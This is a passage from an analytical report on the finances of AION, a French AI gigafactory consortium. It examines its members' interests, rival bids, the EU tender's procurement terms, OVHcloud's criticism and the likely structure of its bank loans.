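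Orange and Iliad have different interests in who sells AION's computing time, since both have cloud businesses that serve large companies and public bodies. When Heydemann listed the cloud services that Orange uses with its business customers, she named Bleu, OVHcloud and Orange's own, but not Scaleway.

The two companies also offer different kinds of sovereignty. Lucas promises technological independence. Heydemann acknowledged that Bleu does not provide this, because its software still comes from Microsoft, but said it protects customers from American law. Customers that cannot easily give up Microsoft's software may therefore prefer Bleu. Cloud Avenue competes with Scaleway more directly. AION could let both companies resell time on the same chips, but its members have not said whether they will.

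Iliad and Orange are also potential competitors to host the main site. Iliad owns half of OpCore, and Orange would own half of its venture with Morrison. Both businesses are aiming for 400 MW, although OpCore's target covers all of Europe. Choosing Montereau over an Orange site would give Iliad, rather than Orange, a share of the rent from the EU-backed part of the project. Ardian also has a candidate to host the site, Verne.

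Iliad could cite Morrison's involvement to argue for Montereau. In May, Reynaud said that Europe could not depend on infrastructure "designed, financed and operated elsewhere". Orange then chose a financial partner from New Zealand, whereas Iliad's partner in OpCore, InfraVia, is French. The difference may matter little to customers mainly concerned about American law, but it is awkward for a consortium that promises European control of the whole AI supply chain.

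If AION chose an Orange site, Scaleway might have to rent space through a competitor. Orange expects its business division, Orange Business, to be the exclusive distributor of the venture's hosting services to large companies, smaller firms and public bodies. A tenant that needed more than 100 MW might be able to negotiate with the venture directly.

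## EDF, Bull, Capgemini, Artefact and the wider group

The other four members of AION have offered electricity, computers, expertise and customers, but none has announced a financial contribution. LeMagIT reported that each partner would have to contribute, as well as the EU. This comes right after the article mentions the €10 billion budget, so it may refer to cash. But the article gives no source for it, and the wording ("contribute to the cause") could also cover land, staff or a promise to buy computing time.

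All four could also earn money from the project. The table's size figures come from the joint statement on Scaleway's website, and the last two columns are inferences from what each company sells.

| Member | Size | What AION might pay it for | What it could put in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF | Revenue of €113.3 billion in 2025 | Electricity, use of land | Sites with grid connections |
| Bull | Revenue of about €720 million | Servers, installation, maintenance | A small investment, orders for computing time |
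| Capgemini | Revenue of €22.5 billion in 2025 | Integration work | Capital, orders for computing time |
| Artefact | 2,000 staff | Help for new users | Introductions to clients |

EDF would mainly be a supplier. A one-gigawatt data centre running constantly would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, or 1.7% of the low-carbon electricity EDF generated in 2025. At an assumed price of €60 per megawatt-hour, EDF would receive about €530 million a year. EDF's most useful contribution would be another of its old industrial sites with a grid connection, like the one at Montereau. Such a site could save AION years of waiting but would cover little of the missing €6 billion. EDF is large enough to invest as well, but in the joint statement its executive Béatrice Bigois said only that it would "fully contribute to this strategic momentum".

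### Bull as a supplier

Bull would probably earn far more from AION than it could put in. It built JUPITER and has won 15 of EuroHPC JU's 18 supercomputer tenders, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Its biggest contract so far is for LUMI-AI, a €388 million system in Finland. The chips for the first phase of a Lot 1 project would cost about €1 billion by the earlier estimate, more than Bull's annual revenue. Bull would have to pay much of that to the chip makers.

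Bull can now offer complete Nvidia systems as well as supercomputers. In June 2026, Bull said the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn would build and test racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in the Czech Republic for sale under the Bull brand. AION may still buy its servers elsewhere, as Scaleway did for its Swedish cluster.

Bull's production capacity could also be a problem. The company spent €80 million expanding its plant in Angers, which now produces 12 racks a month, up from six, and could reach 24 in 2027. The first phase of a Lot 1 project needs about 77 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips, more than six months of current output. Reaching full size would require about 152 more racks. The tender allows 12 months for that expansion, but even with no other customers, Bull would need almost 13 months at its current rate, or just over six at 24 racks a month. These times are approximate because Foxconn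 does part of the work on Nvidia systems, which may also be quicker to assemble than a supercomputer.

#### Public money

The French state completed its purchase of Bull from the IT group Atos on 31 March 2026, in a deal valuing Bull at up to €404 million. Emmanuel Le Roux, Bull's chief executive, told Reuters that the original motive was strategic. In the 1980s the United States stopped shipping supercomputers to France's nuclear agency, which turned to Bull for machines to simulate nuclear tests.

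Any money that Bull or EDF, both state-owned, invested in AION would therefore be public money. If Bull put in €100 million, about a quarter of its value, it would double the French state's financial support for the project, since the government has already promised to order €100 million of computing capacity. The state would get shares for the investment and computing time for the order. Neither would count as the private investment the Commission hopes to attract.

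#### The Czech bid

In October 2026 Bull also joined a competing bid. Bull (2026) announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with České Radiokomunikace (CRA), the infrastructure company that leads the Czech gigafactory consortium. Bull would provide computers, software and engineers, and intends to reserve some of the capacity for its own clients, but it did not promise to invest. The memorandum is the first industrial agreement announced under a French-Czech AI pact signed by ministers from both countries, so the French government appears to approve.

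Bull has commercial reasons to support the Czech project. According to Lupa.cz's *Obří české AI datacentrum bude používat servery vyrobené v Pardubicích*, Bull could supply servers from Foxconn's factory in Pardubice and software from its own teams in Prague and Brno. CRA is already building a data centre near Prague, which it would expand to at least 77 MW if the bid succeeded.

The EU can choose up to four medium-sized projects, so AION and the Czech consortium could both win. But if each needed 152 racks from Bull in the same year, Bull would have to supply 304, more than the 288 its Angers plant could produce at its planned rate.

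The Czech consortium has been much clearer than AION about who would pay. In July 2026 CzechTrade's *Czech Republic Enters the Race to Host One of Europe's AI Gigafactories* (2026) put the cost at about CZK 100 billion, or €4 billion. CRA would provide CZK 70 billion, or 70% of the cost, compared with Iliad's 40% of AION. The Czech government and the Commission would provide the rest of the Czech funding.

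In November Bull signed another memorandum, on AI and cloud infrastructure, with Schwarz Digits, the IT division of a German retail group (Bull, 2026). A company that sells to several consortia has little reason to put much of its own capital into one of them. Bull could more realistically contribute to AION by reserving computing time for its clients, as it has offered the Czechs.

### Capgemini and Artefact as customers

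Capgemini has about twice Iliad's revenue, so it could afford to invest. But in the joint statement, Etienne Grass, the chief AI officer of its consulting arm, offered only Capgemini's experience and global network. Capgemini would normally connect clients' systems to the gigafactory, and the clients would probably pay for most of that work.

It could help more by buying computing time. Grass told LeMagIT that the price of tokens would greatly affect how competitive companies are. Citing research from the US Federal Reserve, he said American companies with more than 250 employees already spend $3,200 a year per employee on tokens, or 2% of payroll, and that this share could rise to 10% or 15%. These figures imply a payroll of $160,000 per employee, far above average American pay, so they may come from an unusual group of companies or contain a mistake.

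If Capgemini's 420,000 employees used tokens at that rate, the tokens would cost the company about $1.3 billion a year. Its actual spending is probably much lower, since most of its staff work outside the United States. Part of the money would also go to model developers rather than data centres. Even so, Capgemini could be a substantial customer through its own use alone.

But Capgemini has already promised some of its spending to Mistral, which has stayed out of AION. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Capgemini was one of five organisations that agreed in August 2026 to buy computing capacity from Mistral, most of it not yet built. Buyers commit for around five years and cannot leave early. In return they receive "European Compute Units", which they can spend on Mistral's services once the capacity opens.

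AION needs contracts of this kind, but Capgemini has not announced one with it. Capgemini could still buy computing power from both AION and Mistral, though its clients will need a limited amount, and Mistral has a contract for part of it.

Artefact is much too small to fill a gigafactory with its own work. At $3,200 each, its 2,000 employees would spend $6.4 million a year on tokens. Its co-founder, Vincent Luciani, told LeMagIT that the company's token use per person had risen tenfold in three months and that many clients had seen similar growth. He fears that companies that do not secure capacity now will run short or pay very high prices later. Use may have started very low, so a tenfold rise could still leave it small, but the rise does explain why a consultancy would want a place in the consortium.

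Artefact is valuable to AION because it has more than 1,000 clients, but it cannot commit them to buying anything. Luciani describes the firm as "technology-agnostic", which clients might doubt if it owned part of the data centre it was recommending.

An order from a member would be weaker evidence of demand than one from an outsider. Stanciuc makes this point about the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, both an investor in Mistral and one of the five buyers. A binding contract with a member would still help AION to borrow, but it would not show that companies outside the group wanted the capacity.

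### The wider group

Maddyness and LeMagIT both counted 28 participants in May 2026. The joint statement names 27, the eight members and 19 supporters, but it introduces the supporters with "such as", so it may leave one out.

| Function | Supporters | Most likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | SiPearl, VSORA | Suppliers |
| Quantum computing | Quandela | Supplier |
| Networks, electrical equipment and building services | Equans, Nokia, Schneider Electric | Suppliers |
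| Data centres | OpCore, Verne | Landlords |
| AI models and software | Hugging Face, Kyutai, LightOn, Multiverse Computing, ZML | Customers or suppliers |
| Public research and computing | GENCI, Inria | Customers |
| Health innovation | Future4Care, PariSanté Campus | Customers |
| IT services | Sopra Steria | Reseller or integrator |
| Banking | Crédit Agricole | Customer, possibly lender |

Few of these organisations are obvious investors. OpCore and Verne would bring money, but it would come from Iliad, InfraVia, Ardian and their lenders. The chip designers need orders from AION to grow. According to Bug's *Europska unija pokrenula natječaj za AI gigatvornice*, the tender allows a consortium to set aside part of its hardware purchases for European start-ups. This would help SiPearl and VSORA but add nothing to AION's funds.

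In a memorandum on the Czech gigafactory, Multiverse Computing said it intended to invest up to €50 million and contract up to 30 MW, according to České Radiokomunikace's *CRA and Multiverse Computing Have Signed a Strategic Memorandum*. It has made no comparable public offer to AION. Nokia also has a larger role elsewhere, as a founding member of a Nordic and Baltic consortium.

SiPearl belongs to ÆTHER, a rival consortium that plans to use SiPearl's chips, according to ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026). In July 2026 ÆTHER was in advanced talks about building its first two campuses near Strasbourg, according to ServerNews' *Консорциум ÆTHER готов взяться за реиндустриализацию и ИИ-возрождение Европы* (2026). AION therefore may not be the only candidate for the French government's order.

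#### Crédit Agricole

The joint statement mentions Crédit Agricole as an example of "user companies", alongside the technological, academic and industrial partners. On that wording, the bank has joined as a possible customer rather than a lender. A large bank has plenty of sensitive data to analyse and good reasons to want computers beyond the reach of American law.

Crédit Agricole could also become a lender, particularly as it is already a partner in developing Verne's campus near Paris. Its own orders would then provide some of the income used to repay its loan. It would probably still decide on the orders and the loan separately, since the staff who buy computing for a bank do not normally approve its infrastructure loans.

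### Mistral and OVHcloud

AION's membership does not appear to have changed since May. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L'Europe parie sur les gigafactories d'IA pour rester dans la course* (2026) listed the same eight companies after the tender opened, and no reports of companies joining or leaving had appeared by early December. Mistral and OVHcloud are still the two most prominent French companies outside the group.

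Mistral was in talks with AION in May, but LeMagIT reported that the company wanted to proceed alone for now. It had already raised €830 million for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, and Maddyness reported that it planned to invest another €1.2 billion in Sweden.

Since then Mistral has become more of a competitor. It aims to have up to 1 GW of capacity across Europe by 2030, as much as AION eventually hopes to reach. In July Microsoft agreed to use part of this infrastructure in a deal worth several billion dollars, and in September Mistral raised €3 billion, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The five organisations that signed up in August include Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution, and the shipping group CMA CGM. CMA CGM's chief executive, Rodolphe Saadé, co-founded the AI lab Kyutai,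 which supports AION, with Xavier Niel and Eric Schmidt.

Mistral could still join AION as a customer. Scaleway already does business with Mistral, and Journal du Net reported in October that Scaleway would soon offer the Mistral Large 4 model. But Mistral now needs customers for its own data centres, so it has less reason to reserve space in AION's or help pay for them.

OVHcloud doubts that the public orders will be large enough, and its chief executive, Octave Klaba, also argues that no single country has enough customers for a gigafactory. CNA's *OVHcloud CEO says public commitment for EU AI gigafactories too small* reports that OVHcloud stayed out of the existing French consortia because they focus on national markets. AION's members talk about serving all of Europe, but all their proposed sites are in France.

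Klaba also complained on OVHcloud's blog that the programme requires everything to be in one building with one power connection. He accepts that early training of a large model needs all its chips in one place, but says answering users' requests works better across several independent sites. He overstates the rule, since the tender allows smaller sites alongside a full-size one.

In September Klaba left open the possibility of a new consortium with heavy users of AI chips, such as the search engine Qwant and the voice-AI company Gladia. Such a consortium might not bring much outside money, because Gladia joined the OVHcloud group in 2026, according to OVHcloud's *Sovereign AI* (2026). The post also says OVHcloud has 110 MW available, enough for up to 60,000 Nvidia B300 chips. That is less than half the 250 MW Klaba gave in September, perhaps because the two figures measure different things.

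OVHcloud would still need one site large enough to meet the tender's minimum. If it found one and bid in France, it would compete with AION and ÆTHER for the government's €100 million order.

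## Public orders and bank loans

Public buyers and banks are two possible sources outside the consortium for the missing €6 billion. Crellin and Marchandon reported that Gaillochet expected money from both. The public buyers will pay only once the site is open, so during construction their orders would mainly help persuade banks to lend.

### How the public money would reach AION

The tender specifications from EuroHPC JU set out the sequence:

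1. France formally promises to pay its share. A bid for a site in a country that has made no such promise is ineligible.
2. AION submits a bid, including an hourly price for each type of chip.
3. If AION wins, EuroHPC JU signs two contracts with it on behalf of the EU and France. A framework contract of about six and a half years sets the general terms, and a purchase contract sets the services and budget for the first phase.
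4. AION builds and equips the site within 18 months, using its own money and loans.
5. The site passes a technical audit and opens. The EU and France then pay in instalments for five years.
6. If the EU finds more money after 2027, EuroHPC JU signs further purchase contracts and AION expands the site.

The tender limits how much the EU can pay each project, and member states must at least match the EU's contribution. The table is based on an exact match.

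| | EU | Member states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1, first phase | €100 million | €100 million | €200 million |
| Lot 1, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Lot 1, both phases | Up to €500 million | Up to €500 million | Up to €1 billion |
| Lot 2, first phase | €200 million | €200 million | €400 million |
| Lot 2, second phase | Up to €800 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €1.6 billion |
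| Lot 2, both phases | Up to €1 billion | Up to €1 billion | Up to €2 billion |

In Lot 1, the first-phase orders are worth €40 million a year. The minimum of 25,000 H100 equivalents could supply 219 million hours of computing time a year. At an assumed €2 per hour, the public buyers would get 20 million of those hours, or about 9%. A lower price would give them more hours but would not bring AION any more money.

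EuroHPC JU expects a generous discount for such a large order, and a lower price improves a bid's score. AION will therefore probably earn less per hour from public buyers than from private ones.

#### The limit of about a third

The EU can contribute up to 17% of equipment spending, and an equal national contribution raises the combined limit to 34%. A Lot 1 project has to spend at least €588 million on equipment in the first phase to receive the full €200 million from both. If it spends €1 billion, as estimated earlier, it still receives €200 million, or 20%.

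The 34% public share applies to AI chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, networks, racks, software and cooling for the equipment, according to an annex to the EuroHPC JU specifications. It excludes the building, the site's general utilities and all running costs, so the public share of the whole project will be well below 34%. Industry experts cited by Fakti.bg make the same point, though their description of the 34% as covering only the AI chips is slightly too narrow.

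#### How much of the money is available

The EU plans to spend up to €5 billion on the programme but has €1 billion available in its current budget, which ends in 2027. The first phase would use all of that €1 billion, with €400 million for four Lot 1 projects and €600 million for three Lot 2 projects. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the EU has not yet agreed. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* describes the programme's headline sums as closer to a fundraising goal than to approved spending.

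A Lot 1 winner would therefore have €200 million in firm orders, with up to €800 million uncommitted. The framework contract also limits how long public orders can last in the second phase. If AION signed in June 2027, the contract would end in December 2033, so an expansion that opened at the end of 2029 would have four years of public orders instead of five, unless EuroHPC JU extended the arrangement.

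Prices in the second phase are uncertain too. EuroHPC JU will adjust 80% of the original price for inflation and for changes in the market price of AI computing. If the market price halved with no inflation, AION's price would fall by 40%. The public budget would not increase, so AION would have to supply two-thirds more computing power for the same money.

### France's €100 million

France's planned €100 million is in addition to its own AI programmes, according to Le Monde Informatique. The sum fits Lot 1, but France could support a Lot 2 bid if partner countries provided another €100 million.

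The €100 million covers only the first phase. To get the full €400 million from the EU for the second phase, AION would need another €400 million from France or other member states. If they offered only €150 million, the EU would presumably pay no more than that. France could offer more than the EU, but the excess would have to comply with EU state aid rules.

France's contribution is enough for only one Lot 1 project. If AION and the rival consortium ÆTHER both bid for French sites and scored well, France would need to find more money to support both.

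It is unclear whether France has completed its budget procedure. EuroHPC JU did not say which member states needed the extra time it allowed for Lot 1. Before the call opened, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* said that a country without an approved 2026 budget could make a provisional promise and confirm it six weeks before bids were due. If the same rule applies to the new deadline, any confirmation is due on 24 December 2026.

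Once France has made a firm promise, it has to pay, but only if a French project wins. According to the FAQs, member states have no role in the evaluation, so the French government cannot choose the winner or simply direct its order to AION.

### Orders or subsidies

"We don't want subsidies — we want public procurement," Reynaud said at AION's launch, according to Maddyness. He compared the role he wanted for public buyers to NASA's role in the growth of SpaceX. NASA bought cargo flights from SpaceX when the company was young, which gave SpaceX income and a customer it could point to.

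There is a good case for public orders. A subsidy makes a data centre cheaper to build but does not show that anyone wants to use it. An order gives the owner a first customer and gives the public computing time for its money. The EU and France also avoid paying for a site that never opens.

The comparison with SpaceX overstates how much public orders would help AION. NASA was one of SpaceX's most important early customers and also paid it for reaching development milestones before the cargo flights began. AION's public buyers would pay nothing until its site opened, and they would probably provide only a small part of its income.

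Reynaud hoped for "several hundred million euros in public orders" from the Commission and the French government together. The €200 million in the first phase is at best the low end of that range. AION would need the second phase to get much more.

#### What the change from grants to orders costs

A 2025 draft presentation by the EU's EuroHPC JU proposed grants of up to 35% of the cost of computing equipment, with purchases of computing time as another option. The later FAQs offered bidders a choice between money upfront and purchases over about five years.

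Under the FAQs, a consortium that chose purchases would have received a larger total to make up for later payment, and could have asked for an advance if a bank guaranteed repayment. The final specifications describe only regular payments after opening, and cap the EU's purchases at 17% of equipment costs with no increase for the delay. The percentage is almost the same as in the 2025 draft, but the money is worth less to a company that has to build before it is paid.

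If AION's investors and lenders require an average return of 8% a year, five yearly payments of €40 million, each made at the end of the year, would be worth about €160 million on the day the site opened and about €142 million when AION signed the contract 18 months earlier. A €200 million grant paid at signing would therefore be worth about €58 million more to AION, and it would reduce the amount AION had to borrow.

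### OVHcloud's calculation

Octave Klaba, OVHcloud's chief executive, calls the public order symbolic. His calculation on the company's blog starts from the €200 million that a Lot 1 project in France would receive in its first phase.

| Step | OVHcloud's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Public orders over five years | €200 million | €200 million |
| Public orders per year | €40 million | €40 million |
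| Minimum spending on equipment | €600 million | €588 million at 34%, €667 million at 30% |
| Yearly revenue if public orders provided the same share | €120 million | €118 million at 34%, €133 million at 30% |
| Yearly revenue needed to break even | €300–400 million | OVHcloud's own estimate |
| Public share of that revenue | 10–15% | 10–13% |

Klaba writes that the public share of equipment spending is 30%, but his results fit the tender's 34% better. His figure of 15% is slightly too high, since €40 million is 13% of €300 million and 10% of €400 million. Neither correction changes his conclusion that AION or any other winner would have to sell well over 80% of its capacity to other customers.

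The calculation depends mostly on the break-even figure of €300–400 million, which Klaba does not itemize. He says only that it has to cover buildings, networks, software, staff, energy and chips that quickly become outdated.

The next table tests it for a site with 30 MW of computing equipment, the top of the range EuroHPC JU suggests for the first phase. The calculation assumes a 34 MW grid connection, a building cost of €10 million per megawatt, electricity at €60 per megawatt-hour and interest of 5% on the whole investment. It also assumes that the equipment lasts five years and the building 25.

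| Yearly cost | Equipment costs €600 million | Equipment costs €1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | €120 million | €200 million |
| Building, power and cooling | €14 million | €14 million |
| Electricity | €18 million | €18 million |
| Interest | €47 million | €67 million |
| Total | €199 million | €299 million |
| Public orders as a share of the total | 20% | 13% |

Staff, maintenance and software would add to the cost. OVHcloud's estimate therefore looks reasonable if the equipment costs €1 billion, but high if it costs €600 million. Even in the cheaper case, public orders would cover at most a fifth of the costs.

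OVHcloud is a rival of Scaleway, so it has an interest in making the project look unattractive. But it may still bid with other partners, and Klaba says he welcomes the EU's initiative. He accepts in his post that companies should find customers and bear the risk themselves. Most of his inputs come from the tender, so readers can check them.

A larger site would not solve the problem. With the maximum second-phase order spread over five years, public buyers could pay AION €200 million a year in total. But to qualify for that order, AION would have to spend about €2.9 billion on equipment, five times as much as for the first phase alone. If the other costs grew in proportion, OVHcloud's break-even figure would rise to €1.5–2 billion a year, and public orders would still cover 10–13% of it.

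The firm order of €200 million equals 2% of AION's announced €10 billion budget, and the full €1 billion equals 10%. These percentages compare five years of income with the cost of construction. The public would not pay directly for any of the building work.

### Whether enough customers would come

If OVHcloud's estimate is right, AION would need €260–360 million a year from private customers to break even in its first phase. That is close to Scaleway's entire yearly revenue, roughly €300 million by the earlier estimate.

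The result also depends on how much of the time customers use the chips. If OVHcloud's figure refers to a site with 25,000 H100 equivalents, the operator would have to charge an average of about €1.40–1.80 per hour for each one with all of them in constant use, or about €2.00–2.60 at 70% use.

The doubts about demand that Fakti.bg reported mainly concern training. The experts in the article estimate that training accounts for 30% of current demand and running finished models for 70%. They therefore object to a rule that, according to the article, requires gigafactories to split their computing resources equally between the two.

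#### The half-and-half rule

The EuroHPC JU specifications contain no such rule for the whole site. They contain two other equal divisions, which may have caused the confusion.

Half of the computing time that public bodies buy in Lot 1 is for tools and platforms on which specialists develop AI, and half is for ready-made services, such as access to finished models. In Lot 2 the split is 60% to 40%. The buyers can change these shares by up to 10% in the first contract and adjust them further in later ones. The development share does not have to be used for training, because those platforms can also run finished models.

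When scoring bids, evaluators will award up to 15 points for technical performance, half for tests of training and half for tests of running models. A site that performed poorly in the training tests would lose points, but its owner could still use most of the chips to run models for private customers.

AION could therefore follow demand more freely than the experts suggest. It would still have to buy chips and networks suitable for training very large models, because the EU's definition of a gigafactory includes the ability to train them. Such networks are expensive, and customers who only want to run models may not pay extra for them.

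#### Replies to the doubts

The European Commission does not appear to have answered the experts' doubts directly. Virkkunen came closest when she told journalists in Lisbon that the 77 initial proposals had been a very positive surprise and that the larger projects were still on track, Diário de Notícias reported. But the proposals show willingness to supply computing power, not to buy it.

*EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, describes the joint purchase as "a strong public anchor" for private investment. An order worth 10–13% of revenue is a useful start, but most data-centre lenders would want a larger commitment.

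The tender allows large cloud companies, including American ones, to rent capacity as anchor customers and run their own services on it. They would not have to meet all of the gigafactory's sovereignty rules, though the operator would still have to screen the people using their services. A bidder that relies on a few such customers at first must explain how it will attract a wider range of European users.

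For AION, a large American tenant would solve a financial problem but create the same political one as at Verne's campus.

AION's members do not seem to have replied to the doubts either. In their joint statement, published by EDF, they list user companies without mentioning any orders. AION will need firmer commitments from customers by the February deadline, because evaluators will look for letters of intent or signed contracts.

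### What lenders would ask for

Lenders to a project like AION would mainly look at who has promised to pay, what they could sell if the borrower failed, and how long the equipment would keep earning money.

#### Signed customers

A five-year contract with public buyers is good security because they are very likely to pay, but it can support only a small loan. At 5% interest, payments of €40 million a year for five years could repay a loan of about €173 million. Banks usually want a margin for error. If they required €1.30 of income for every €1 due, they would lend about €133 million.

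Even that estimate is generous, because it counts the whole €40 million as available for repayments. AION would first have to pay for electricity and staff, or the public buyers would receive no computing time and could stop paying. The firm public order might therefore support about 2% of the missing €6 billion. AION would need private customers or guarantees from the members to borrow the rest.

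Under the specifications, the EU is legally committed only to the first phase, so second-phase orders would be worth much less to a bank today. A cautious lender would probably finance the expansion separately, once EuroHPC JU had signed a contract for it.

#### Collateral and the life of the chips

Collateral is property that a lender can take and sell if the borrower stops paying. A building with a large grid connection is better collateral than AI chips, which lose value much faster.

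The next table shows why this affects the length of a loan. In this hypothetical example, a company buys chips for €1 billion, borrowing €700 million of it. The chips lose an assumed 35% of their remaining value each year. The company repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over five or seven years.

| End of year | Resale value of chips | Still owed on five-year loan | Still owed on seven-year loan |
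|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €650 million | €560 million | €600 million |
| 2 | €423 million | €420 million | €500 million |
| 3 | €275 million | €280 million | €400 million |
| 4 | €179 million | €140 million | €300 million |
| 5 | €116 million | €0 | €200 million |

With the five-year loan, the bank could sell the chips at any point and recover almost all its money. With the seven-year loan, selling them would leave it €77 million short after two years and €125 million short after three. Banks would therefore want AION to repay quickly or put in more of its own money. Fast repayment would require high income from the first year, when AION would still be looking for customers.

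#### Who would borrow

A project company could take out the loans, but AION's members have not yet announced one. EuroHPC JU prefers that bidders set one up but does not require it. To bid through a new company, AION must create it before the deadline.

If the members bid as a group instead, each will be liable for the whole contract. Even Artefact would formally share responsibility for a project that costs billions. Smaller members could avoid this by joining as subcontractors.

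A new company would limit that risk but would have no financial history. Bidders need average yearly revenue above €200 million over the last three financial years. The new company could rely on the accounts of a larger one, such as Iliad or Orange, but EuroHPC JU could then ask the larger company to sign the contract or guarantee that AION would carry it out. Banks might ask for a similar guarantee for their loans. Either request would bring back some of the risk the members had hoped to avoid.

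A public oversight body has to approve any substantial change in a gigafactory's ownership, so Ardian would want to know in advance the terms on which its fund could eventually sell its stake.

#### What the bid has to show

The tender will force AION to be much more specific about money than it was in May. Financial feasibility counts for 40% of the quality score, as much as the technical plan. Within it, evaluators will award up to 25 points out of 100 for investment commitments, and a bid with fewer than 15 fails.

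For the first phase, a bidder must state its total investment, its sources of equity and debt, and the expected cost of that money. It should support these with signed contracts, binding letters of intent or term sheets, which outline the main conditions of a loan or investment. It also has to test its budget against higher energy prices, equipment delays and weaker demand. Independent financial institutions will assess whether the business is sound enough to get bank loans.

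Iliad said it was ready to spend €4 billion, but it would also need to show how much it would put into the first phase and in what form. Evaluators will accept a less detailed plan for the second phase, so AION could submit a strong bid without securing the full €10 billion.

The specifications also mention possible support from the European Investment Bank, national public banks and InvestAI, the EU's AI investment programme. A public bank might accept a longer loan or more risk than a commercial one, but AION would still have to repay the loan as well as supply the computing time that EuroHPC JU had bought.

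El Derecho lists Banco Santander as a member of the Spanish bid's consortium, alongside the Spanish and Catalan governments. In AION, the bank Crédit Agricole is only a supporter.

### How the other €6 billion might divide

This illustrative example assumes that Iliad spends its €4 billion mainly on chips. Of the other €6 billion, €5 billion pays for buildings, power and cooling, and €1 billion for more computing equipment. It also assumes that banks lend 70% of the cost of the buildings but only 50% of the cost of the equipment, because equipment loses value faster.

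| | Cost | Equity | Debt | Length of loan | Yearly repayment with 5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | €5 billion | €1.5 billion | €3.5 billion | 20 years | €281 million |
| Extra equipment | €1 billion | €0.5 billion | €0.5 billion | 5 years | €115 million |
| Total | €6 billion | €2 billion | €4 billion | | €396 million |

In this example, owners other than Iliad would have to provide €2 billion and banks would lend €4 billion. The equipment loan makes up an eighth of the debt but nearly 30% of the yearly repayments, because its term is much shorter.

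If the banks again wanted €1.30 of income for every €1 due, AION would need about €515 million a year after running costs. Even if none of the money from public orders went on electricity or staff, the firm order of €40 million would cover only a tenth of the repayments. The largest possible second-phase order would raise that to about half, but only for a few years of a 20-year loan.

If AION's income after running costs fell 23% below the €515 million, it would have just enough to pay the banks and nothing left for its owners. If it fell further, the owners would have to add money or ask the banks for more time. Iliad would be exposed to the same fall because its chips would depend on the same customers.

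AION could raise this money in stages. It could borrow for the first 100–150 MW, sell that capacity, and use the customer contracts to finance the next building. Banks would consider this much safer than lending €4 billion at the start, but AION's growth to a gigawatt would then depend on how quickly customers signed up.
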